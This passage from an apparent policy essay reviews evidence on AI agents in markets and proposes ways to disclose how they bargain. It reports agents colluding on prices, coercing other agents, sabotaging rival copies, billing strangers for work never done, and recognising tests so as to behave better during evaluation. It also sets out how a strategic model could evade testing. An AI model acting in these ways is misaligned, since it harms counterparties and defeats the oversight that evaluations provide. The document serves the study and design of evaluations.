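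Other tests suggest that the effect would be large. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests AI systems that manage other AI systems, an explicit rule against coercion reduced the worst escalation in every model tested, according to TechRepublic. In the catering simulation ContractSim, telling agents not to be the first to breach a contract sharply reduced how often they did so.

The prospect of punishment also seems to have affected how the models behaved. Opus 4.8 turned down one proposal because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs concluded that it generally declined out of fear of the consequences. In one game, Opus 5 ignored refund requests after reasoning that there was no clear penalty. The same models might therefore behave better in a real market, where companies face courts, regulators and angry customers, or worse in a market where nobody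 is checking.

Fable 5's conduct is harder to excuse because it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it later in the same run under the name of market stabilisation. A tester who asked the model about price-fixing would have got a reassuring but misleading answer. However, Fable 5 also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated, so some of its misconduct may not carry over to customers it believes are real.

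### Effects that appear only in groups

A supplier agent and a buyer agent can each pass every test alone and still behave badly when they meet. In an experiment based on something they had seen in real use, Anthropic's researchers asked three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

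The researchers ran this 120 times for each model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. In some of the Mythos runs, the truce came only after one agent had locked the others out. An ordinary test with one agent and one task would have shown only that the agent could program well and finish its work.

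In several runs, Mythos 5 agents called a truce and agreed to settle the matter with a speed contest between the three versions. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the losers kept their word and gave up the program. They would have scored very well on promise-keeping, but they had abandoned the task their users had given them. The packaging buyer might likewise keep an agreement that the manufacturer would never have signed, so a deployer needs to know what its agent will promise as well as whether it keeps its promises.

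Copies of a model also tend to fail together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with requests, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. A single agent doing this would have caused only minor trouble. Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum where they can agree on rules for using such a system. Whether that works depends on the agents' instructions as well as the model, so a developer could not establish it by reporting on the model alone.

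Groups of agents can be gullible in ways that are hard to predict from their members. Anthropic had one agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could have caught the liar by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' share of correct decisions fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. In another test, four agents each had some facts that the others lacked, and these pointed to a different answer from the facts they all shared. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 percent. Making agents more suspicious would help with the lying scout but hurt in the group discussion, where they have to believe a colleague who is the only one reporting a fact.

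### Agents with real money

Observing real businesses could show whether any of this holds outside a simulation, but so far it has shown more about honesty than about bargaining.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and an order to make as much money as possible. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. None of the seven businesses earned anything in 72 hours. The episode weakens the argument that agents deceive outsiders only because they know the outsiders are simulated. But the agents hardly negotiated with anyone, so it provides no evidence about concessions,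 and they were following an order that few sensible companies would give.

Andon Labs has also run real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, six models and more than 500 human users, with monitoring for deception and attempts to scam customers. In its newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses. The rules prohibited unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026). All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. The three models made only 12 sales in total, too few to estimate how an agent treats its counterparties.

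The best field evidence on collusion is older and concerns simpler software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly changed how they set prices, for example by reacting faster to rivals. Since a station might have adopted the software because its profits were already changing, they used adoption decisions made at the brands' headquarters, which were less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

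Profit margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with nearby competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because a station without competitors should also have gained if the software had merely become better at predicting what drivers would pay. The researchers observed no agreement between the owners.

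### Model, instructions or market

Even evidence this good does not establish the cause. Suppose packaging prices rise after three suppliers put AI agents in charge of sales. The model may tend to match its rivals' prices, which would be a matter for its developer. The suppliers may have told their agents to protect margins, which would make the deployers responsible. Or there may be so few sellers, with prices so easy to see, that almost any competent agent would charge more. In that case, changing the model would achieve little, and the problem would be one for a competition authority.

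The arena does not fully separate these causes either. Between July and September, Anthropic's entry changed from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and its rivals changed from GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 to GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5's repeated refusals are good evidence that the model itself had changed, because it considered collusion and decided against it. But GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 could have formed no cartels because they lacked willing partners.

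A simulation can answer the question if the tester replaces one model while keeping its rivals, its instructions and the market rules the same, and then changes only the instructions. Nobody can rerun a real market, but records could narrow down the cause. If deployers stored the model version and instructions with each deal, an investigator could compare prices just before and just after a developer's update, at firms that had changed nothing else. The researchers in Germany had to infer from prices which stations were using the software.

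## How standardized tests are gamed

Suppose a regulator turned one of these market simulations into a standard test, and manufacturers began to choose buying agents by their scores. Developers would then profit from a better score even if their agents did no better with real suppliers. A developer can train its model on the test, test one configuration and sell another, or run many tests and publish only the results it likes. The model can also recognise the test and behave better until it ends. Some of this can happen without anyone meaning to cheat.

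### Training on the test

Test material tends to leak. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure facts online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the test's answers have appeared in academic papers, blog posts and programmers' discussion pages, where a model taking the test can find them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 also identified the test and decrypted its answers.

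A model can learn how a good player behaves in a bargaining game, even though the game has no answer key. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects the classic games to be in models' training data already. Deliberately preparing a model would also take little data, since 400 worked examples were enough to shift GPT-4o's play in the prisoner's dilemma.

Training on material that resembles the test is harder to spot than training on the test itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer acting in good faith could produce a similar result by training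 a buying agent with simulated suppliers until it stopped overpaying them, though it might still overpay real ones.

### Recognising the test

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the latest figure on recognition. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

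The 96 percent refers to considering that something may be a test, which is different from concluding that it is one. A model that suspected a test everywhere would have no reason to treat real suppliers differently from simulated ones. A test score becomes misleading when the model can tell tests from real use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how well GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, could tell tests from real use. They gave separate copies of the model complete transcripts and asked them to classify each one. The copies classed at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from every kind of standard test as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. The format often revealed the test, for instance through exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. When GPT-5.2 took the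 alignment tests itself, only 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples included explicit reasoning that it was being tested, so counting such remarks may understate how well a model can recognize a test.

Telling a model that it is dealing with real users helps only partly. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told in their instructions that they were deployed still indicated 15 to 55 percent of the time that they were being tested.

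The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Kaplan cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. At least one newer model seems to differ. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt models into cheating. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative, because it rests on a couple of days' work and one environment. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws. The 4.1 percent cheating rate that Gray Swan reports for the same model could therefore reflect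 honesty, recognition of the test, or both.

Developers' documents do not settle whether models behave better because they recognize a test. In Anthropic's audits, the share of transcripts in which recognition influenced a substantive choice rose from 32 percent for Opus 5 to 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. But cheema points out that Anthropic's card gives little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute also disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in one set of tests because of better training or because they recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any alignment assessment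 because the model so often mentioned being tested.

Models also make the opposite mistake, taking real targets for simulated ones. During a security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replicated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation.

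*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of four frontier models sabotaging safety research. That result is less reassuring if the models would have acted differently had they been sure the work was real.

### Siding with the grader

A model may also adjust its behaviour to what it believes a test rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of one training run. The run used reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's output and training favours whatever scores well. A model that aims to do the task and one that aims to satisfy the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards doing the task properly.

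To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
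|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version would score very well on a promise-keeping test if it knew the test rewarded kept promises, and very badly if it thought the test rewarded results. Neither score would predict how it would act for a manufacturer when no one was grading it. These versions had no safety training, so the numbers do not describe any product. The trend matters more, because developers are using more reinforcement learning, and Højmark and colleagues expect models' tendency to adapt to the grader to grow with it. They instilled the beliefs about what was rewarded through training because a capable model that reads them in its instructions may suspect a test and give the answer it thinks the evaluator wants.

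### How recognition distorts a score

Suppose suppliers manage to exploit a buying agent in 40 percent of its real dealings. When the agent recognises a test, it is more careful, and simulated suppliers exploit it only 5 percent of the time. If it recognises a share r of the tests, its reported rate is:

5% × r + 40% × (1 − r)

If the agent recognises 60 percent of tests, the reported rate is 19 percent (3 points from recognised tests plus 16 from the rest). If it recognises 96 percent, the reported rate falls to 6.4 percent (4.8 plus 1.6), about a third as high, even though the agent is no safer.

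The ranking of agents can also change. Suppose a competing agent recognises nothing and loses 15 percent of the time everywhere. It would rank above the first agent if the first agent's loss rate is taken as 19 percent, but below it if the rate is taken as 6.4 percent. A manufacturer that relied on the 6.4 percent figure would buy the first agent, which suppliers exploit more than twice as often as its competitor.

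Running more tests makes the wrong answer look more certain. After 1,000 tests, a conventional 95 percent confidence interval around 6.4 percent would run from about 5 to 8 percent, far below 40 percent.

It would help to report separately the runs in which the agent showed no sign of recognizing the test. In 1,000 tests there would be 40 such runs, about 16 of them with successful exploits, which would imply a true exploit rate of roughly 26 to 55 percent for runs of this kind. But this works only if the tester can tell when the agent has recognized a test.

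The 6.4 percent figure is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 40 and 5 percent are invented and the institute's 96 percent concerns suspicion in alignment tests.

### When a test stays informative

Game theory can show how useful a test is when the system taking it adapts to it. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it only if it writes no insecure code in any of them. Customers will then use it 10,000 times. The company initially sees a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would rather write insecure code once released.

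A misaligned assistant that misbehaved at a fixed rate of 1 percent would have about a 0.004 percent chance (0.99^1000) of passing a test of 1,000 trials. The odds that an assistant which passed is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. Most confidence in testing rests on reasoning like this.

A strategic assistant that can always tell a test from real use behaves well in 1,000 tests and pursues its own goals once deployed, so the company learns nothing from the test results about how it will behave in real use.

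If the assistant can never tell, it has to misbehave with the same probability p in both settings. Assume it gains 1 each time it misbehaves after release and nothing otherwise. Its expected gain is then:

(1 − p)^1000 × p × 10,000

This is highest when p is 1/1001, or about 0.1 percent. The assistant then passes about 37 percent of the time and, if it passes, misbehaves in about 10 of its 10,000 uses. The test therefore usually catches the misaligned assistant, and when it doesn't, the assistant still misbehaves only rarely. Running 10,000 tests would leave the chance of passing at about 37 percent but cut expected misbehaviour after release to about one case.

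Real systems fall between these extremes because they sometimes see a clue about whether they are being tested. Suppose the packaging buyer's real work includes something no test reproduces, such as a payment confirmed by a real bank. A strategic agent can behave perfectly until it sees such a confirmation. If these clues are common enough, testing reveals nothing, no matter how many tests are run. Clues that appear only in tests can do less damage. The agent behaves well when it sees one, but when it doesn't, it may assume the situation is real, and then a test without clues can catch it. Testers should therefore worry most about features of real work that their tests lack.

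The company must also be able to recognise misbehaviour. This is difficult in bargaining, because paying more after a threat is sometimes sensible. A regulator could not fail an agent for a single concession, so an agent could keep its worst habits and still pass, as long as it conceded no more often than the regulator allowed.

Kovařík and colleagues present these models as simple illustrations, and none of them requires the AI to have real desires. The AI only has to act as if it were strategic, whether through training or by its developer's design.

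### Testing one configuration and selling another

Kaplan shows how much a test can miss when it uses only one setting. He trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He measured self-interest by asking whether the model would turn down extra resources, access or influence that its task did not need. He tested the model both with and without reasoning before it answered.

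| Harmful share of the training answers | Change in acceptable answers, reasoning on | Change in acceptable answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

At 75 percent, a test with reasoning on would have detected no change, but the same model was 30 points worse with reasoning off. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a manufacturer could do this to its buying agent without suspecting that the published result no longer applied. The experiment used a small model and deliberately bad training data, and the effect may be weaker in commercial models, but reporting the reasoning setting takes little effort.

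Testers of commercial models often evaluate a slightly different version from the one customers buy. Anthropic released version 5.1 of its top model in two forms. It ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations can use directly, while the public gets Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. Those safeguards cover subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, so they may make little difference to bargaining. METR (2026) used an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 to assess how well the model can do AI research. It recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before it published them. The institute's 96 percent figure also comes from a pre-release version.

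A product can also change after release. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Reporting only the favourable results

A developer can game a test through selective reporting, without changing the agent or the test. Suppose suppliers exploit an agent in 20 percent of all dealings, tests included, and its developer runs ten batches of 50 tests. There is about a two in three chance that at least one batch will show a rate of 12 percent or less. If the developer publishes only that batch, the report will understate how often the agent is exploited, even though every number in it is accurate.

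A developer can also choose which game to use in the test. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of broken promises varied so much between games that a company free to pick one could have published a perfect score.

The documented cases are milder and mostly involve unclear reporting. cheema found the audit results in Anthropic's card incomplete, and the wording so confusing that the extent of recognition was hard to establish. METR states in its evaluation summary that it worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. Neither case shows that Anthropic hid a bad result. But readers can see an outside tester's unedited account only if the tester has the right to publish it.

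### What happened in other industries

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run in a cleaner mode during it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving, and Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and the EU later added road tests to its approval of new cars.

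Kovařík and colleagues give two smaller examples. Some smartphones run faster when they detect a common benchmark. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, then began to reject them after a firmware update. A delay of several months made the change harder to catch.

When New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations in the early 1990s, surgeons could improve their scores without hiding any deaths, by declining risky patients. The economist David Dranove and co-authors compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, and concluded that the report cards had shifted surgery towards healthier patients and left sicker ones worse off. In a survey of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons published in 1996, 63 percent said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill. Adjusting the scores for patients'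 health did not prevent this, because surgeons knew things about their patients that the adjustment missed. A developer that chose which simulated suppliers its agent faced in a test could improve the agent's score in the same way.

Restaurant grades are a more disputed case. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grade cards in their windows in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent, which would mean that kitchens had become cleaner. In 2019 Daniel Ho and co-authors found that this result did not hold up, largely because a salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began. Unannounced inspections make it hard for restaurants to clean up just for the inspection day, but scores clustered just above the 90 points needed for an A, which suggests that some inspectors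 rounded up.

The results of bank stress tests depended heavily on who ran them and how harsh they were. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested 19 large banks and told 10 of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, and four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The Federal Reserve later ran banks' data through its own models, so a bank could not use its own optimistic one. It also changed the scenario every year and, for most of the programme's history, kept the details of its models secret, so banks could not prepare for one fixed test.

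Road tests were the hardest to game because they measured ordinary use. Changing the scenario and having someone other than the firm run the test also helped. Risk adjustment and letter grades were easier to game, since surgeons could choose their patients and inspectors could raise a restaurant's score just enough to earn a better grade.

### Which remedies work

| Remedy | Training on the test | Recognition | Different configuration | Selective reporting |
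|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out variants | Strong | Weak | None | Weak |
| Surprise retests of the deployed agent | Partial | Strong if the approach looks real | Strong | Partial |
| Outside testers | Partial | Partial, with access to the model's internals | Only if they test the product sold | Strong if they control publication |
| Checks against deployment records | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong if the records are complete |

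Held-out variants are versions of a test that the developer has never seen. Chen and colleagues would create them by drawing new payoffs and wordings from a large pool. These variants make memorised answers useless, but they are less effective at preventing a model from detecting the test, because it can recognise an unfamiliar prisoner's dilemma as a test just as easily as a familiar one. Chen and colleagues would therefore add a legal rule that treats test detection as circumvention.

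Surprise retests come closest to showing how an agent behaves in actual use. For example, a regulator could pose as an ordinary supplier, with a real company name and real boxes for sale, and see whether a manufacturer's packaging-buying agent gives in to pressure. The agent would be running on the manufacturer's own instructions and settings. Such tests are slow and expensive, so a regulator could run only a few for each agent. They would be better for checking a suspicious score than for producing the original one.

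A retest after an update also has to distinguish real change from chance. Kaplan does this by first testing an unchanged model twice, which should show no difference. With 30 questions in six wordings each, his method could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points when the model nearly always gave the same kind of answer. When the model's answers varied more, the method could detect only shifts of 6.5 to 11 points, and would have needed 50 to 140 questions to detect a 5-point shift. Bargaining behaviour varies a lot, so a retest with a handful of scenarios would miss all but large changes.

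Using outside testers takes away the developer's control over which tests are run and, if the testers' contract allows it, over which results are published. But models can still recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with this problem. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from that access, but some evidence supports its argument. Kaplan cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. In Kaplan's own experiment, the retrained model's internal readings changed steadily while its answers looked normal.

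Checking scores against deployment records is the most promising remedy, and OpenAI has tried a version of it. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, forecast how common each kind would be after release, and compared the forecasts with real traffic. The prompts looked much less like a test, and the model suspected one at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

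The forecasts were useful but uneven. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual tests on the same categories. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst miss was on how often the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to fixable differences between their test software and the real product.

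The method would need changes before it could measure bargaining. The ChatGPT data excluded business customers and companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, and most buying agents would belong to these groups. The method also regenerates only one reply, while a supplier exploits an agent over many rounds in which each offer depends on the last. A tester would need a simulated supplier to continue the negotiation from a real starting point.

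Agents that use tools are also hard to test, because an unreleased model cannot safely place real orders. In tests on its own staff's coding work, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model could draw on the original records and files, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real thing 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

OpenAI could do all this because it had the conversations. In the packaging buyer's case, the manufacturer and its suppliers hold the emails, orders and payments that would show whether the agent's score was right, and the developer may never see them.

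## Proposals for a disclosure requirement and the objections to them

Developers know how their models behave by default, but the companies that deploy agents hold the records of what the agents do. A disclosure requirement therefore has to specify who runs the tests, who files the results and who may read them. Chen and colleagues offer the most detailed answer, which relies on accredited testers. Other proposals start with agent IDs, incident reports or agreements between companies whose agents interact.

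### Certification by accredited testers

Chen and colleagues propose that an accredited evaluator put an agent through economic games and simulated institutions, vary the payoffs and roles, and estimate from its choices what it appears to value. The evaluator would test the agent through a programming interface, so the developer would not have to publish its code or training data. Chen and colleagues compare this to a bank stress test, in which the regulator checks that a bank would survive a bad scenario without asking what each manager believes.

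A certificate would cover a "deployment envelope", meaning one model version with its system prompt, tools, field of use and the decisions it may make by itself. The certificate would lapse or require new tests if the model, prompt, tools or field changed. If the food manufacturer let its packaging buyer also buy machinery, the old certificate would no longer apply.

Developers would get legal protection if they passed the tests, documented them, and disclosed information about the reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. If the agent later caused harm, a court would presume that the developer had not been negligent unless the other side showed otherwise. A stricter version would make insurance compulsory for high-impact systems, on the theory that insurers would then demand certificates.

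This protection covers developers but not deployers, even though the envelope includes things that only the deployer controls. The manufacturer, for example, writes the instructions that may determine whether its agent bullies suppliers, but it would get no protection for testing them. Extending the presumption to deployers would give them a reason to test.

A board set up by regulators could choose different tests for different fields, such as a competitive-price benchmark for pricing agents and trust games for agents that manage other people's money. The trust game comes close to testing whether an agent keeps its promises, because the evaluator varies how tempting it is to keep the entrusted money. But the games that Chen and colleagues list include no threats and no opponent that searches for weaknesses, so a buying agent could pass them all and still give in when a supplier threatens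 to stop deliveries.

Chen and colleagues accept that a profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour outside the games that produced it. Their evidence on whether trained preferences carry over is mixed. The "moral" version of GPT-4o scored 0.97 on part of a test for social bias, up from 0.72, but it hallucinated as much as before.

The proposed rule that test detection counts as circumvention borrows from emissions law, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test, whereas a language model may recognise a test even if nobody built it to do so. A rule that voided a certificate whenever the agent suspected a test could disqualify most of the best models. A more workable rule would void the certificate if the agent behaved materially better when it recognised the test than when it did not.

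### The September memo and the agent profile

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* presents the outcome of a 2026 workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The memo, published in September, sets out five areas for action:

- Identify: standard agent IDs and model registries, so that investigators can trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
- Evaluate: sandboxes that test how agents behave with other systems, including conflict, collusion and adversarial influence.
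- Monitor: continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of the agents.
- Report: ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: liability, insurance and procurement standards.

The five do not include a duty to disclose dispositions, but evaluation would produce the results needed for disclosure, and procurement standards could get them to buyers without a new law. If large manufacturers refused to buy an agent without results on threats and promises, sellers would have a reason to run the tests. The memo's summary does not specify who should do this work. Eight days after the memo was published, a seminar announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) addressed which actors were best placed to do it.

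Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a rival design, which came out of a workshop of 25 people in August. Each agent would have an identifier that works like a licence plate. It reveals little by itself, but a registry can use it to find the person or company responsible for the agent. The registry would also hold an "agent profile" that lists the agent's underlying models, the evaluations it has been through, whom it acts for and what it may do. A supplier could consult the profile before buying a machine for a large order, and ignore it when selling one pallet of boxes. Companies could adopt the design using existing technical standards.

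Results on strategic dispositions would clearly fit in the profile, although the proposal doesn't require them. Hadfield and colleagues also want developers to publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, describing how their models behaved in real use. Some of the data would go only to auditors or regulators. They argue that publishing the cards would not be onerous because developers already have most of the data. This argument is more convincing for jailbreak attempts than for bargaining, since a developer rarely knows what another buyer would have paid for the same boxes.

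### Where shared rules make disclosure possible

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the rules the agents' owners share. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent, such as when the buying agent sends invoices to the manufacturer's own accounting agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept a shared set of rules, for example as members of an online packaging marketplace. In "open environments", agents interact without shared rules, such as when the buying agent contacts whatever suppliers it finds on the internet.

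Their report makes no policy recommendations, but its tiers suggest where a disclosure rule could work. The manufacturer can inspect and change its own agents, so it has little need for a formal filing about them. A marketplace operator could make test results a condition of membership and provide a sandbox where members test their agents against each other, which no member could do alone. Such rules would have to be compulsory to reveal collusion because, as Reid and colleagues point out, the owners of colluding agents usually profit from it.

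Strategic dispositions probably matter most in open environments, where any counterparty may be looking for a weakness. But disclosure is also least dependable there, because nobody can compel an unknown agent's owner to disclose anything and the other side can rarely verify a claim. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that every counterparty may be adversarial. The manufacturer would still benefit from knowing how exploitable its own agent is, but should give little weight to an unknown supplier's claims about its agent.

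The people an agent negotiates with may also switch to using agents without telling anyone. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, whose negotiators are currently human. If the suppliers switch to agents, results from tests that imitated human negotiators may no longer hold.

### Who would file what

The developer is the natural party to report a model's defaults. It could run every new model through the same bargaining tests under three standard sets of instructions: one neutral, one that stresses profit and one that stresses keeping promises. The differences in results would show customers how much their own instructions might change the model's behavior.

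The deployer would report on the agent as configured. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer's tests are not enough because deployers and users can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or build software around it that makes it better at pursuing goals. If a manufacturer deploys a buying agent, for example, only the manufacturer knows that the agent can place orders of up to $50,000 and has been told never to let the production line stop.

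Many manufacturers would buy a finished purchasing agent from a specialist company, which rents the model. Chan and colleagues count those who build the software around a model as developers too. Under that definition, the specialist would file results for the product as sold, and the manufacturer would need to test only what it had changed.

The developer would also have to tell its customers when an update shifts the defaults. These shifts can be large. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3 percent of the time. Google's small models moved the other way, from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A manufacturer that upgraded its buying agent within either family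 would have had a very different agent, even with the same instructions.

### An example form for a buying agent

The form below is for the packaging buyer, and all its figures are invented. It tests cooperation with monthly forecasts. Both firms do better if both are honest, but the buying agent can exaggerate how many boxes it will need so that the supplier keeps spare stock, and the supplier can exaggerate its delivery times to give itself more slack.

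| Line of the form | Result (invented) | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested configuration | Model version 4.2 with reasoning on; instructions of 3 November; price-search and ordering tools; packaging orders up to $50,000; no employee present | Regulator and manufacturer; suppliers see only the date and field of use |
| Honest forecasts after the supplier was honest | 92% | Everyone |
| Honest forecasts after the supplier was dishonest | 8% | Everyone |
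| Loss to the strongest exploiter tried | 6% of order value, compared with 1% to an ordinary supplier | Regulator and manufacturer |
| Agrees to pay $100 more when there is no threat | 4% | Regulator and manufacturer |
| Agrees when refusing would cost it $50 | 5% | Regulator and manufacturer |
| Agrees when refusing would cost it $150 | 14% | Regulator and manufacturer |
| Agrees when refusing would cost it $1,500 | 71% | Regulator and manufacturer |
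| Keeps a promise when breaking it would save 5% | 95% | Everyone |
| Keeps a promise when breaking it would save 20% | 78% overall; 70% in runs with no sign that it recognised the test | Everyone |
| Sample size | 200 negotiations for each condition, 2,000 in all | Everyone |
| Runs in which it showed signs of recognising the test | 35% | Everyone |

An honest supplier can see from the two forecast lines that the agent will usually be honest in return, and a dishonest supplier can see that it will not get away with much. Neither could have learned anything useful from the average of the two forecasts, 50 percent.

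The line for requests without a threat shows that the agent seldom pays more just because a supplier asks, so the rise from 4 to 71 percent is mostly a response to the threats. Paying $100 to avoid losing $1,500 can be sensible. But a supplier that can stop the production line will usually get a higher price, so the manufacturer might require a person to approve any price rise that follows such a threat.

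With 200 negotiations, the true rate behind the 14 percent figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 20 percent. Threats of that size would therefore probably not benefit the supplier in the earlier example, which needed a rate above 20 percent.

The second promise line has two results because the agent showed signs of recognising the test in 70 of the 200 negotiations. It kept its promise in 65 of those 70, and in 91 of the other 130, or 70 percent. A supplier deciding whether to buy a machine should rely on the 70 percent figure, though even that is reliable only if the tester noticed every case of recognition.

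The regulator's copy should describe the exploiters the tester tried and how much time each one had to search for a weakness, because a better exploiter might have taken more than 6 percent.

### Immature measures

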